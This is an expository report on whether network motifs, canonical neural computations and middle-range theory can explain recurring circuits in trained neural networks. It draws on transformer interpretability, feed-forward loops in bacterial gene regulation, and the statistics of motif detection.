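# Network motifs and canonical neural computations as models for explaining recurring circuits in trained neural networks

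## Background: circuits, motifs and theories of the middle range

Biologists use the ideas of network motifs and canonical neural computations to explain why similar structures recur in living systems. A network motif is a small wiring pattern that occurs in a network significantly more often than in a stated null model, a family of randomized networks that keeps chosen features of the real one. A canonical computation is an operation that the brain appears to apply in different regions and to different problems. Systems biologists explain motifs in gene networks by what they do for the cell, and neuroscientists explain canonical computations by what they achieve for the brain. Artificial neural networks, the systems behind today's language models, also develop internal structures that seem to recur from one network to the next. These structures form during training without anyone designing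 them, and whether explanations like these can account for them is an open question.

### Neural networks and training

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with a great many adjustable numbers, called weights. A language model is a neural network that turns text into numbers and passes them through a series of layers. Each layer combines its inputs according to its weights and applies a simple nonlinear step. The intermediate results are called activations. After the last layer, the model outputs a probability for every word, or piece of a word, that could come next.

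Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list four ingredients of such a system: an architecture (the form of the function), a dataset, a task, and a learning rule. The task takes the form of a loss, a number that measures how badly the network does on the data. A language model's loss is high when it gave a low probability to the word that actually came next. The learning rule is usually some version of gradient descent, which in its plainest form is

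θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)).

Here θ stands for all the weights and L for the loss. The gradient ∇L points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so subtracting it moves the weights in the direction that lowers the loss fastest. The learning rate η sets the size of the step. Training starts from random weights and repeats this step a very large number of times.

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that people therefore choose how a network learns but not what it learns. Their survey covers mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what computations a trained network performs internally. Researchers in this field can record every weight, activation and gradient, an advantage most biologists lack. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity, because the four ingredients interact in so many dimensions at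 once that people cannot predict what a network will learn even when they know the learning rule exactly.

### What happens inside a transformer

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector (a list of numbers). Each layer adds its output to this vector, and *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the running total at each token's position the residual stream. In a standard layer, attention heads move information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms the information at each position separately. Apart from a rescaling step that most analyses set aside, the stream at any depth is the original token vector plus everything that earlier components have added, so researchers can ask what a single component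 contributed.

An attention head distributes its attention by comparing vectors. It computes a "query" from the stream at the current position and a "key" from the stream at that position and each earlier one. The better a key matches the query, the larger the share of attention its position receives. A(i,j) is the share that position *i* gives to position *j*, and the shares given by each position add up to one. The head also computes a "value" vector v(j) at each position, takes the weighted average r(i) = Σ A(i,j) v(j), multiplies the result by an output matrix and adds it to the stream at position *i*. In the field's shorthand, the head reads from the positions it attends to and writes at its own. Elhage and colleagues emphasize that two operations are separable: the query and key weights determine where the information comes from, while the value and output weights determine what is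 moved and in what form.

Their paper analyzes very small transformers, with at most two layers and no MLPs, at a time when GPT-3 had 96 layers. A model with no attention layers can predict the next token only from the current one, so at best it learns pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama". One attention layer lets earlier tokens affect the prediction too. Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it, developed only in models with at least two attention layers. The paper's stated aim was to find patterns or "motifs" in small models that would carry over to larger ones, so this line of research used biological vocabulary from the start.

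### Circuits and ablation

A circuit is a set of connected parts of a trained network that together carry out an identifiable computation. Barez and colleagues define it formally as part of a graph of the network's computation. The nodes may be components such as attention heads, or "features", which are patterns of activation that correspond to a concept and influence the behaviour associated with it. The edges are flows of information. Some researchers look for the smallest set of components that reproduces a capability, such as deciding which of two numbers is larger, across a whole dataset. Others trace how a network arrived at its answer to one particular input. The first approach is a more natural starting point for claims about recurring circuits, because the trace of a single answer may not apply to any other.

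Ablation is the basic test of a proposed circuit. The experimenter removes the activity of one part, or replaces it with something uninformative such as its average over many inputs, and checks what the network can no longer do. If ablating one attention head stops a model from repeating a name that appeared earlier in the text but leaves its grammar intact, that is good evidence that the head contributes to copying. It is weaker evidence about how the head contributes, or whether it acts alone. A null result is also hard to interpret, because other parts of the network sometimes compensate for the missing one. Researchers call this the hydra effect.

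Claims about recurrence also depend on what counts as a unit. In a gene network, the units are fairly clear before anyone starts counting patterns. A trained network comes with neurons and heads, but single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, and the methods that search for better units give finer or coarser ones depending on the experimenter's settings. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) question the assumption that a network has one correct decomposition, and suggest judging a decomposition by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a given purpose. This seems right for understanding one model, but it makes comparing many models harder, because two groups that decompose networks differently may not be counting the same thing.

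### Two models from biology

A network motif is a small pattern of connections that occurs far more often in a real network than in randomly shuffled versions of it. In a circle of friends, for example, two people who both know Ann often know each other too, which forms a triangle. To test whether the triangle is a motif, one could shuffle the friendships at random, keeping each person's number of friends the same, and count the triangles again. Biologists have done this with transcription networks, in which the protein products of some genes raise or lower the activity of others. According to *Network motifs*, a short statement from the Weizmann Institute laboratory that defined the idea, the same few patterns appear in these networks from bacteria to mammals, and each can work as a small device such as a filter or a pulse generator. One of the best studied is the feed-forward loop, in which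 X acts on Z both directly and through Y.

A canonical computation is like working out a percentage, which is the same operation for exam marks and votes, whether done on paper or on a calculator. The standard neural example is divisive normalization, which divides each unit's response by a constant plus the pooled activity of a group of units. Neuroscientists first proposed it for the primary visual cortex and have since applied it to smell, hearing, attention, decision-making and other functions. *Hierarchical neural circuit theory of normalization and inter-areal communication* presents it as a description of the computation, which various mechanisms can implement.

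Two circuits can therefore be called "the same" because they share wiring, as copies of a motif do, or because they perform the same operation, as instances of a canonical computation do. Researchers have to test separately whether copies of a motif share a function, and instances of a canonical computation may have quite different wiring. Induction heads look more like instances of a canonical computation, since researchers define them by what they attend to and predict rather than by their weights.

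### Theories of the middle range

A theory of why induction heads form would cover many networks but leave most of what they do unexplained. The sociologist Robert Merton called theories of this scope "theories of the middle range". In *On Sociological Theories of the Middle Range* (1949), he placed them between the small working hypotheses of day-to-day research and the attempt at a single theory of all social life, which he thought premature.

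According to Merton, theories of the middle range usually start from a simple idea with testable consequences. For example, Robert Boyle pictured the atmosphere as a "sea of air", and Blaise Pascal inferred that the pressure should be lower on a mountaintop than at its foot. Merton's sociological example is relative deprivation, the idea that people judge their own situation by comparison with others like them. It implies that a badly hit family surrounded by worse-hit ones may feel comparatively fortunate after a disaster, whereas common sense suggests that the families who lose most will feel most deprived. Survey evidence supports the theory. People's sense of being better off than others rose with actual loss, and fell only in the group with the highest losses. The idea also applies well beyond disasters. Merton distinguished an empirical generalization, which is an isolated statement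 that two things go together, from a theory, which supplies assumptions from which such regularities follow.

In *Middle-range theory*, the philosopher Nancy Cartwright (2020) uses "middle" to refer to both abstraction, how far the concepts stand from particular detail, and generality, how many cases the claim covers. Much middle-range theory concerns mechanisms, which can be underlying structures, chains of causes, or loose laws of the kind common in psychology. Underlying structures matter most for this report. Pressing a lever has different effects on a toaster and a toilet because their parts are different and arranged differently. Regularities of this sort hold only where the right structure is present, so we cannot tell where a theory applies if it omits the structure.

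Kaidesoja, in *A Dynamic and Multifunctional Account of Middle-Range Theories*, divides such theories into a conceptual framework, a mechanism schema (an abstract and deliberately incomplete description of a mechanism) and the cluster of particular explanations that use the schema. In a middle-range theory of learned circuits, the framework would define what a circuit is and when two networks have the same one. The schema would describe how the parts produce the computation, or how training produces the parts, without the details of any one model. The cluster would contain worked cases from different networks, ideally including some where the circuit fails to appear. The theory would also have to specify the architectures, data and training methods to which it applies. Elhage and colleagues' two-layer condition for induction heads is a modest example of such a limit. A list of models that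 contain induction heads would not be enough, because it implies nothing about the next model. Barez and colleagues caution that an intervention that steers one model's behaviour may fail in another.

Esser (2026), in *Theories of Middle Range*, calls Merton's concept overly indeterminate and argues that explaining social facts requires at least one general law, which has to come from the level of individual action because no such laws exist at the level of social structure. The objection has some force for circuits, where it is easy to name a pattern and call the name a theory. But it is easier to meet for neural networks than for societies, because the lower-level rule, the training update, is known exactly. It is still hard to explain how that rule produces a particular circuit.

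### Three questions about a recurring pattern

Whether a pattern recurs, what it does and why it is there are separate questions that are easy to confuse. One of Cartwright's running examples shows the danger. Political scientists widely agree that democracies do not go to war with one another, but they disagree about why. Some credit democracy itself, others the Cold War or a shared culture. If democracy merely coincides with the real cause, spreading democracy will not spread peace. Similarly, a circuit found in twenty language models may be there because it is useful, or because all twenty share an architecture and much of their training text. These explanations lead to different predictions about a twenty-first model with an unusual design.

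Whether a circuit counts as recurring depends on how networks are compared. Simon and colleagues review evidence that networks with different random starts, and even different architectures, learn similar representations of their inputs, and that the similarity grows with network size and performance. They add that the apparent convergence depends heavily on the similarity measure. Similar representations are also weaker evidence of recurring circuits than similar circuits would be, since two networks could encode the same information and compute with it differently.

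Ablation and related experiments test what a pattern does, but they don't establish why it is there. The thumping sound of a heart is useful to doctors, but selection did not favour hearts for making it. The sound is a by-product, and some circuits may be by-products too.

A pattern that is more than a by-product can be explained in three main ways. In an optimality explanation, a structure is present because it does best on a stated measure under stated constraints. A rival design that scores higher under the same constraints counts against this. In an equilibrium explanation, a state arises because the process leads there from many starting points, whichever path it takes. Training runs that settle in different places count against this. In a task-demand explanation, any system of a stated kind that performs the task must contain the structure, so one network of that kind that performs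 the task without it is enough to refute the explanation. The Weizmann Institute's suggestion that evolution keeps arriving at the same motifs "perhaps because they are the simplest and most robust circuits" for their jobs is an optimality explanation, and it remains tentative until someone has compared the alternatives.

### A biology and a mechanics of learning

Simon and colleagues propose a division of labour that bears directly on the third question. They describe mechanistic interpretability as the biology of deep learning. It finds and describes the features and circuits in trained networks, and so far it is largely qualitative. Alongside it they want a physics, which they call learning mechanics, a mathematical theory of training that would predict measurable quantities, mostly coarse averages over the whole network. Such a theory would be too low-level to explain what a circuit means,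 but it could explain how circuits form. Researchers could also use it to test assumptions that interpretability work usually takes for granted, for example that a circuit occupies a small and identifiable part of the network.

On that last point they borrow the line that nothing in biology makes sense "except in the light of evolution". They hope that learning dynamics will play the same role for circuits that evolution plays for organisms. They also compare the similarities between networks to convergent evolution, in which species facing similar problems arrive at similar solutions.

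The analogy between training and evolution is a helpful reminder that a trained network has a history, and that its parts may make sense only in light of that history. The analogy is limited, because evolution works on populations whose members vary and reproduce at different rates, whereas gradient descent adjusts a single set of weights all at once, in whatever direction lowers the loss locally. Appealing to training dynamics also doesn't establish whether a circuit is an optimum, an equilibrium or a by-product, just as appealing to evolution doesn't establish this for an organ. But researchers have a much better chance of finding out for a circuit, because they can rerun training from a new random start, or change only the data, and see whether the same circuit forms.

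## How the feed-forward loop works in gene regulation

Biologists have tested what the feed-forward loop does by removing one gene or one binding site from a living bacterium and timing the resulting changes. These experiments give an unusually clear answer, but it is narrower than it first looks because the same wiring can do opposite things.

### Genes, transcription factors and the loop

A gene is a stretch of DNA from which a cell makes a protein. The cell first copies the gene into RNA (transcription) and then builds the protein from that copy. Copying starts at the promoter, a stretch of DNA next to the gene. Proteins called transcription factors bind there and make copying start more often (activators) or less often (repressors). Signals such as sugars or small messenger molecules switch transcription factors between active and inactive forms. This switch is fast, whereas a new protein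 takes tens of minutes to build up, and the feed-forward loop depends on this difference.

In a feed-forward loop, transcription factor X regulates gene Z both directly and through a second transcription factor, Y, which also regulates Z. Each of the three connections can activate or repress, which gives 2³ = 8 types. A loop is coherent if the direct and indirect paths have the same effect on Z, and incoherent if they have opposite effects. Two repressions in a row count as an activation, since repressing a repressor raises Z's expression.

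In *The Incoherent Feed-forward Loop Accelerates the Response-time of the gal System*, Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2006) counted 138 feed-forward loops in the bacterium *E. coli* and 56 in baker's yeast, many more than chance would produce. Two of the eight types of loop are far more common than the others. *Analysis of feedforward loops*, a chapter of an online course on biological circuits, gives the share of each type.

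| Type | X on Y | Y on Z | X on Z | *E. coli* | Yeast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent 1 | activates | activates | activates | 37.7% | 46.4% |
| Coherent 2 | represses | activates | represses | 3.5% | 9.0% |
| Coherent 3 | activates | represses | represses | 10.5% | 0% |
| Coherent 4 | represses | represses | activates | 8.0% | 0% |
| Incoherent 1 | activates | represses | activates | 28.0% | 37.4% |
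| Incoherent 2 | represses | represses | represses | 2.7% | 5.5% |
| Incoherent 3 | activates | activates | represses | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Incoherent 4 | represses | activates | activates | 4.4% | 0% |

These counts require some judgement. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues treated each operon (a group of genes that the cell transcribes together) as a single unit, because an operon that regulates itself can look like a loop if its genes are counted separately. They also counted a transcription factor as an activator if it activates a gene when a signal molecule is present and represses it otherwise. *A meta-analysis of Boolean network models reveals design principles* (2024), which covers 122 published models of gene networks, leaves some loops unclassified because the sign of a connection depends on conditions. A diagram that labels each connection plus or minus therefore simplifies what the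 molecules do.

### Why the coherent loop delays its output

Take the commonest type, in which all three connections activate, and suppose that the promoter of Z works as an AND gate, so that Z needs both active X and enough Y. At the start X is present but inactive, and there is no Y. When the signal arrives, X becomes active and the cell begins to make Y at a constant rate β. The cell also loses Y in proportion to the amount present, at a rate α, so

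dY/dt = β − αY.

The level stops changing when production equals loss, at the steady state Yst = β/α. Starting from zero, Y rises as

Y(t) = Yst(1 − e^(−αt)).

Let K be the level of Y that Z needs. Putting Y(T) = K and solving for T gives the delay before Z switches on:

T = (1/α) ln[1/(1 − K/Yst)].

Most proteins in growing bacteria are stable, and their concentration falls mainly because the cell grows and divides. Growth halves the concentration once per generation, so α equals ln 2 divided by the generation time. With a 30-minute generation and K at half of Yst, the delay is T = (1/α) ln 2, or 30 minutes. The delay is less than five minutes if K is a tenth of Yst and about 100 minutes if K is nine tenths of Yst. If K is higher than Yst, Z never switches on.

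Switching off involves no such delay. When the signal ends, X becomes inactive, and production of Z stops at once because the AND gate requires both inputs, even though plenty of Y is still present. The Z protein already in the cell still takes a generation to halve, as it would under any control scheme. Biologists call this behaviour sign-sensitive delay because the delay depends on whether the signal has gone up or down.

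Brief signals therefore have no effect. In the example with K at half of Yst, a 10-minute pulse raises Y to only about 21 percent of its steady state, so Z stays off. This derivation assumes a sharp threshold for simplicity. *Analysis of feedforward loops* repeats the calculation with a promoter that responds gradually to Y and still finds a delay, though a shorter one.

The gate matters far more. With an OR gate, either X or Y is enough to switch on Z, so X can start Z immediately. When the signal ends, Z stays on until Y has decayed from Yst to K, which takes (1/α) ln(Yst/K), again 30 minutes if K is half of Yst. The delay has moved from the start of the signal to its end, although the connections and their signs are the same.

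### Why the incoherent loop gives a pulse and a faster response

In the common type of incoherent loop, X activates Z and also activates Y, which represses Z. There is no Y when the signal arrives, so the cell makes Z at a high rate β₁. Once Y passes its threshold, production of Z falls to a lower rate β₂. If Y takes long enough to accumulate, Z overshoots its final level β₂/α and then falls back to it. If Y shuts off production of Z completely, the final level is zero and the cell makes a single pulse of Z.

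The incomplete case also speeds up the response, measured as the time Z takes to reach half its final level. A stable protein under simple control, with no loop, takes one generation however strong its promoter is, because a stronger promoter raises the final level along with the initial rate. The incoherent loop separates the two. Until Y takes effect, Z rises as (β₁/α)(1 − e^(−αt)), so it reaches half of β₂/α after

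t½ = (1/α) ln[2F/(2F − 1)], where F = β₁/β₂.

The response time is one generation when F is 1, meaning Y has no effect. It falls to 0.42 generations when Y halves Z's production and to 0.15 when Y cuts it to a fifth. Y speeds up only the rise in Z. After the signal ends, Z declines by dilution like any other stable protein.

### Experiments in living bacteria

These results describe three genes in isolation. In a cell, each gene has other connections, so it was unclear whether the loop would still behave as predicted.

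*E. coli* uses glucose in preference to other sugars. When glucose runs out, a messenger molecule called cAMP activates the transcription factor CRP, which helps to switch on genes for using other sugars. In the arabinose system, CRP is X, a second activator called AraC is Y, and the genes that break down arabinose are Z, controlled by something close to an AND gate. Mangan, Zaslaver and Alon (2003), in *The coherent feedforward loop serves as a sign-sensitive delay element*, exposed the bacteria to sudden steps in cAMP and tracked the response with green fluorescent protein, which makes cells glow in proportion to the activity of a chosen promoter. For comparison, they used the lactose genes, which CRP also activates but without a loop. They used a chemical to keep the lactose genes' separate repressor inactive.

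*Analysis of feedforward loops* reproduces curves in which the lactose promoter reached 5 percent on the normalized scale about 9 minutes after the step up, and the arabinose promoter reached it after about 23 minutes. Both fell to half roughly 33 minutes after the step down. When the bacteria move between growth conditions, stray pulses of cAMP occur on a similar timescale to the delay, and the loop could filter these out.

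This is the predicted pattern, but the arabinose and lactose systems differ in more than the loop. An experiment on the genes for the flagella, the rotating tails with which *E. coli* swims, has a better control. Two activators, FlhDC and FliA, add their effects at the promoter, which works much like an OR gate. Kalir, Mangan and Alon (2005), in *A coherent feed-forward loop with a SUM input function prolongs flagella expression*, compared normal cells with cells in which they had ablated Y by deleting the gene for FliA. The flagella genes switched on at about the same time in both. An hour after the signal stopped, expression was at 92 percent of its starting level in the normal cells and 68 percent in the cells without FliA. The delay comes at the end of the signal, as expected with an OR gate, and it depends on Y.

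Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues tested the incoherent loop in the galactose system, where CRP activates both the galactose genes and the gene for GalS, which represses them. They grew bacteria on a little glucose and plenty of mannose, another sugar. When the glucose ran out, the cells kept growing on mannose and CRP became active. The team measured fluorescence about every three minutes. Expression from the galactose promoter overshot its final level and then settled. It reached half that level after 0.34 ± 0.04 generations, or about 15 to 30 minutes at the growth rates in the experiment.

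| Condition | What differs | Time to half the final level |
|---|---|---|
| Normal promoter, no inducer | loop intact | 0.34 generations |
| Normal promoter with D-fucose | a galactose look-alike disables the repressor | more than one generation |
| Promoter without its main repressor site | the repressor can hardly bind | about one generation |
| Lactose promoter | CRP control without a loop | more than one generation |

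The results agree well with the model, but two details limit what they establish. Both ways of disrupting the loop affect repression of the galactose genes, and a second repressor, GalR, binds at the same site although it is not part of the loop. A more specific test would keep GalS at a constant level and cut only the connection from CRP to GalS. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues discuss such a circuit and argue that it would respond more slowly, but they did not build it.

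The fast response occurs when there is no galactose, and expression reaches only about a tenth of the level the inducer produces. One proposed explanation is that a starving cell benefits from quickly making a small stock of the proteins that detect and import galactose, in case some appears. This is plausible, but the experiment did not measure whether faster cells grow better, so it does not show whether selection preserved the loop for that reason.

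### Does wiring determine function?

The AND and OR versions of the coherent loop show that a wiring diagram does not determine behaviour, even when it includes the signs of the interactions. Ingram, Stumpf and Stark (2006) argued this more generally in *Network motifs: structure does not determine function*, using another common motif, the bi-fan, in which two transcription factors each regulate the same two genes. They modelled the transcription factors, RNA and proteins with differential equations, and tested five variants based on bi-fans in yeast with steady and pulsed inputs. They found no behaviour characteristic of the motif, which could respond in very different and even opposite ways depending on its parameters and internal arrangement.

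The bi-fan is an easy case for showing that wiring does not determine function, though, because all its connections are one step long and nothing in the wiring makes one input arrive later than another. The feed-forward loop has a short path and a long one. *Nonlinear delay differential equations and their application to modeling biological network motifs* (2021) traces the loop's main behaviours to the difference in delay between these paths and the logic by which Z combines them. The wiring creates the difference in delay but does not specify the logic, so it partly determines the loop's function. Ingram and colleagues' result for the bi-fan does not count against this. Their broader warning about inferring function from wiring still holds, because the size of the delay depends on K/Yst, which no wiring diagram shows, and a loop with a very low threshold has a delay too short to matter.

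Payne and Wagner (2015) took the objection further in *Function does not follow form in gene regulatory circuits*. They used Boolean models of three-gene circuits, in which each gene is either on or off and a fixed rule sets its next state from the current states of all three. Three genes have eight joint states, so each gene has 2⁸ = 256 possible rules, which gives nearly 17 million combinations for the whole circuit. They examined all of them. Circuits with identical wiring could produce many different patterns of gene expression, and most patterns could come from more than one wiring, so a circuit's function generally cannot be inferred from its wiring, or its wiring from its function.

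In *Form and function in gene regulatory networks*, Ahnert and Fink (2016) replied by redefining "function." Any Boolean circuit eventually settles into a fixed state or a repeating cycle, and the starting states that lead to the same outcome form its basin. Ahnert and Fink examined how the states divide among basins, measured by basin entropy, and how varied the cycle lengths can be. Basin entropy is zero if all eight states of a three-gene circuit lead to one outcome, and one bit if they split evenly between two. Across all 104 distinct three-gene wirings, they found that structure does determine these general properties.

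Both results can be true, since one concerns the particular pattern a circuit produces and the other concerns its range of long-run outcomes. But the reply relies on basin entropy, which measures where a circuit ends up and not how quickly it gets there, so it does not capture sign-sensitive delay. Explaining what a loop does for a bacterium requires the narrower sense of function, and in that sense the critics are right that wiring alone is not enough. A defensible design principle for the coherent loop has to specify the signs, the gate and a range of thresholds as well as the connections, which makes it a modest claim that an experiment can refute.

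### Loops inside larger structures

Feed-forward loops rarely occur alone. In *Organization of feed-forward loop motifs reveals architectural principles*, Gorochowski, Grierson and Di Bernardo (2018) distinguished twelve ways in which two coherent loops can share parts. Two of these account for 80 to 90 percent of cases in the gene networks of *E. coli* and yeast. In one, a master regulator sits at the top of otherwise separate loops, as CRP does in the loops for several sugars. In the other, the same regulators X and Y control several target genes.

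The second arrangement can activate genes in a fixed order, which a single loop cannot do. Suppose that two targets need Y at 20 and 80 percent of its steady state. With a 30-minute generation and AND gates, the formula for T gives delays of about 10 minutes for the first target and 70 for the second. This order could suit a structure that the cell has to assemble in stages. The delay of each loop is still recognizable, and the order follows from these delays.

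That need not hold in general. Gorochowski and colleagues describe simulations in which Burda and co-workers evolved artificial gene networks to perform chosen functions. When the functions were simple, each motif that emerged had a separate job. With more complex functions, motifs still emerged, but their roles were less distinct and could be understood only as part of the whole network. Gorochowski and colleagues also found an excess of feed-forward loops in a lake food web, an air traffic network and European Union email. If those loops have a function, it is not the gene-regulation delay derived above, because these networks have no promoters and no proteins that must accumulate.

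In the galactose experiment, by contrast, the loop behaved as the isolated model predicted despite its other connections. Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues take this as support for the idea that cells wire motifs together in ways that preserve their separate functions, much as engineers reuse standard electronic circuits. The loop was not isolated, since GalS represses its own gene and GalR acts on the same promoter. But several of the other feedbacks depend on galactose, which is broken down by the enzymes and induces the pumps that import it. The cells that showed the fast response were growing on mannose with no added galactose, so those feedbacks had little to act on. The experiment is therefore a fair test of how the loop behaves among its neighbouring transcription factors, but a weaker test of how it behaves in a cell living on galactose.

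## Testing whether a pattern occurs more often than chance

The experiments on the arabinose and galactose genes show what particular feed-forward loops do. Calling the loop a network motif is a separate claim that the whole network contains more of these loops than chance would produce. Whether it does depends on how researchers define chance, and they have disagreed about that since 2004.

### Counting, shuffling and counting again

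Milo, Shen-Orr and colleagues at the Weizmann Institute introduced the standard test in *Network Motifs: Simple Building Blocks of Complex Networks* (2002). They represented each network as nodes connected by arrows. In a gene network, an arrow runs from the gene for a transcription factor to each gene it regulates. Arrows can connect three nodes in 13 ways and four nodes in 199 ways, and a computer counts how often each one occurs.

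The computer then shuffles the network by repeatedly picking two arrows at random, such as A→B and C→D, and swapping their targets to give A→D and C→B. It skips a swap if either new arrow already exists. After many swaps the wiring is random, but each node keeps the same number of incoming and outgoing arrows. The computer makes 1,000 shuffled networks and counts the patterns in each.

Keeping the number of arrows at each node fixed makes the test stricter. The team's map of *E. coli* has 424 nodes and 519 arrows, an average of 1.22 outgoing arrows per node. If the arrows were placed at random, any particular arrow would exist with a probability of about 1.22/424. A feed-forward loop needs three arrows, and there are about 424³ ways to choose X, Y and Z, so we would expect about 1.22³, or 1.8, loops. The shuffled networks contain 7 on average, because some nodes have many arrows and form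 loops by chance.

The real network has 40. (Mangan, Itzkovitz and colleagues counted 138 in 2006, so the total depends on the map.) The Z-score expresses the excess in standard deviations:

Z = (observed count − mean of shuffled counts) / standard deviation = (40 − 7)/3 = 11.

The published value is 10, since the paper rounds the other figures. The table gives some of the paper's results. In the bi-parallel pattern, one node acts on another through two separate intermediates.

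| Network | Pattern | Real count | Shuffled count | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* genes | feed-forward loop | 40 | 7 ± 3 | 10 |
| *E. coli* genes | bi-fan | 203 | 47 ± 12 | 13 |
| Yeast genes | feed-forward loop | 70 | 11 ± 4 | 14 |
| Yeast genes | bi-fan | 1,812 | 300 ± 40 | 41 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | feed-forward loop | 125 | 90 ± 10 | 3.7 |
| *C. elegans* neurons | bi-fan | 127 | 55 ± 13 | 5.3 |
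| *C. elegans* neurons | bi-parallel | 227 | 35 ± 10 | 20 |

Z-scores are a poor measure of effect size. The *E. coli* network has nearly six times as many feed-forward loops as its shuffled versions, while the network of neurons in the nematode *C. elegans* has only 1.4 times as many. Z-scores also tend to rise with network size. One electronic chip in the study, with almost 24,000 nodes, has a Z-score of 400 for the same loop.

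In their supplementary methods, Milo and colleagues set three conditions for a motif. Fewer than 1 percent of shuffled networks may have at least as many copies of the pattern as the real network, the pattern must occur in at least four completely separate sets of nodes, and the real count must exceed the shuffled average by more than 10 percent. One published motif seems to break the last rule. Food chains of three groups of species occur 3,219 times in the food web of Little Rock Lake, against a shuffled average of 3,120, an excess of only 3 percent.

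A larger pattern may also be common only because it contains a smaller one that is common. A feed-forward loop with one extra arrow attached, for example, will turn up often in any network that is rich in feed-forward loops. For four-node patterns, the team therefore used shuffled networks with the same number of each three-node pattern as the real network. After an initial shuffle, the computer measures the remaining mismatch as

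E = Σ |V(real) − V(shuffled)| / (V(real) + V(shuffled)),

where V is the count of a three-node pattern and the sum runs over all 13. It keeps swapping arrows, accepting every swap that lowers E and occasionally one that raises it, so that the search does not get stuck, and stops when E reaches zero. For three-node patterns, the equivalent precaution is to preserve the number of two-way connections at each node.

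### Motifs without selection

A shuffled network has no structure beyond these matched counts, so a pattern can exceed the shuffled count just because the real network has some other kind of structure. Artzy-Randrup, Fleishman and colleagues (2004) demonstrated this in *Comment on "Network Motifs"*. They placed 900 nodes on a 30-by-30 grid and connected them at random, with a probability that fell with distance. This rule doesn't favour any pattern, yet the feed-forward loop, the bi-fan and the bi-parallel pattern all had Z-scores above 2 when compared with 2,000 shuffled versions of the network. Milo and colleagues had reported the same three patterns as motifs in *C. elegans*.

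Two nodes that are close to a third are usually close to each other, so short connections tend to form triangles. Randomizing the network by swapping the targets of its connections replaces short connections with long ones and breaks up the triangles. The worm's neurons also connect mostly to their neighbours, so the test would find motifs in such a network even if evolution had never favoured one pattern over another.

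Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also grew networks by preferential attachment, in which each new node tends to connect to nodes that already have many connections. When the arrows ran from older nodes to newer ones, feed-forward loops were significantly more common than in shuffled versions of the network. When the direction of each arrow was random, the loops were significantly rarer than in the shuffled versions. Anyone treating the test as evidence of selection would conclude that evolution favoured the loop in the first network and disfavoured it in the second.

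The grid shows that distance between neurons could have produced the worm's motifs. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues also called this more likely than selection for function, but a toy network cannot establish that. Milo, Itzkovitz and colleagues (2004) replied in the same issue of *Science* with *Response to comment on "network motifs"*. Itzkovitz and Alon, who both contributed to the reply, then calculated which patterns distance alone would produce in *Subgraphs and network motifs in geometric networks*.

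One of their results is that if connections depend only on distance, there should be three feed-forward loops for every feedback loop, whatever the exact distance rule. Three nodes with one arrow between each pair can be arranged in eight ways, because each arrow can point in either direction. In two of these arrangements the arrows form a circle, which is a feedback loop, and the other six are feed-forward loops. The full neuronal network of *C. elegans* has about 22 feed-forward loops for every feedback loop, and the network of strong connections, with at least five synapses each, has no feedback loops at all. The three-to-one ratio assumes that nodes have broadly similar numbers of connections, and hubs would raise it, but distance alone clearly doesn't explain the worm's network well.

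Adding direction to the distance model improves the fit. Itzkovitz and Alon also modelled networks whose connections mostly point one way, as they might if signals flow from sensory neurons in the head to motor neurons. This model comes close to the full network for patterns without two-way connections. It cannot explain why two-way connections are so common, and it fits the strong connections badly. For one pair of four-node patterns, it predicts a ratio of 0.8 to 1, but the real ratio is 0.08 to 1. Itzkovitz and Alon concluded that biological function had probably shaped the network as well. The mismatch supports only the weaker conclusion that the geometric models leave something out, which could be function or the way the nervous system grows.

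*Spatial Embedding and Wiring Cost Constrain the Functional Layout* reports that in the mouse cortex, too, a model in which connections become rarer with distance matches the frequencies of three-node patterns much better than one that ignores distance. A null model for a brain should therefore include distance. Artzy-Randrup and colleagues considered a spatial null model unsuitable for transcription networks, so the grid example does not weaken the case that the loops in *E. coli* occur more often than chance. The preferential attachment example gives more reason for caution about those loops.

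### Problems with the statistics

Even with the right null model, the test can give misleading probabilities. Researchers often convert a Z-score into a probability by assuming that the shuffled counts follow a normal distribution (a bell curve). *Intrinsic limitations in mainstream methods of identifying network motifs in biology* (Fodor, Brand and colleagues, 2020) showed that this assumption sometimes fails. Suppose that a pattern appears once per shuffled network on average, and that copies arise independently. The standard deviation is then also 1, so five copies give a Z-score of 4. Under a normal distribution, about one shuffled network in 30,000 would have at least five copies, but the correct figure is about one in 270.

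Overlapping copies make the problem worse. Two regulators that share ten targets form 45 bi-fans, one for each pair of targets, and a single swap that removes one shared target destroys nine of them. *Detecting local network motifs* (Birmelé, 2010) uses this clumping by looking for places where copies of a pattern concentrate, instead of at the total count. Its null model sorts nodes into classes with different probabilities of connecting.

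Milo and colleagues avoided assuming a normal distribution by counting how many shuffled networks contained a pattern at least as often as the real one. With 1,000 shuffled networks, however, this method cannot establish a probability much below one in 1,000, which may not be low enough when testing many patterns. At a threshold of 1 percent, 212 tests would produce about two false motifs on average in a network with no structure. In *Compression-based inference of network motif sets*, Bénichou, Masson and Vestergaard (2023) considered all of the almost 10,000 patterns of three to five nodes. Testing that many at the same threshold would produce about 100 false motifs.

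The usual remedy, the Bonferroni correction, multiplies each probability by the number of tests. A five-node pattern then needs an uncorrected probability below 0.000005 to be significant at the 5 percent level, and showing this by direct counting would take about a million shuffled networks. Even with 212 tests and 1,000 networks for each, the lowest corrected probability possible would be about 0.2. The excess of loops in *E. coli* is so large that it would very likely remain significant after correction, but the worm's excess, 125 loops against 90, is less certain to.

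The counts also depend on one another. Ginoza and Mugler (2009), in *Network motifs come in sets*, repeated the swapping procedure on the *E. coli* network, which contains only four of the 13 three-node patterns. One is the feed-forward loop. The other three are open patterns with two arrows, in which one node acts on two others, two nodes act on one, or the three nodes form a chain. Each open pattern's Z-score was equal or very close to the negative of the loop's Z-score.

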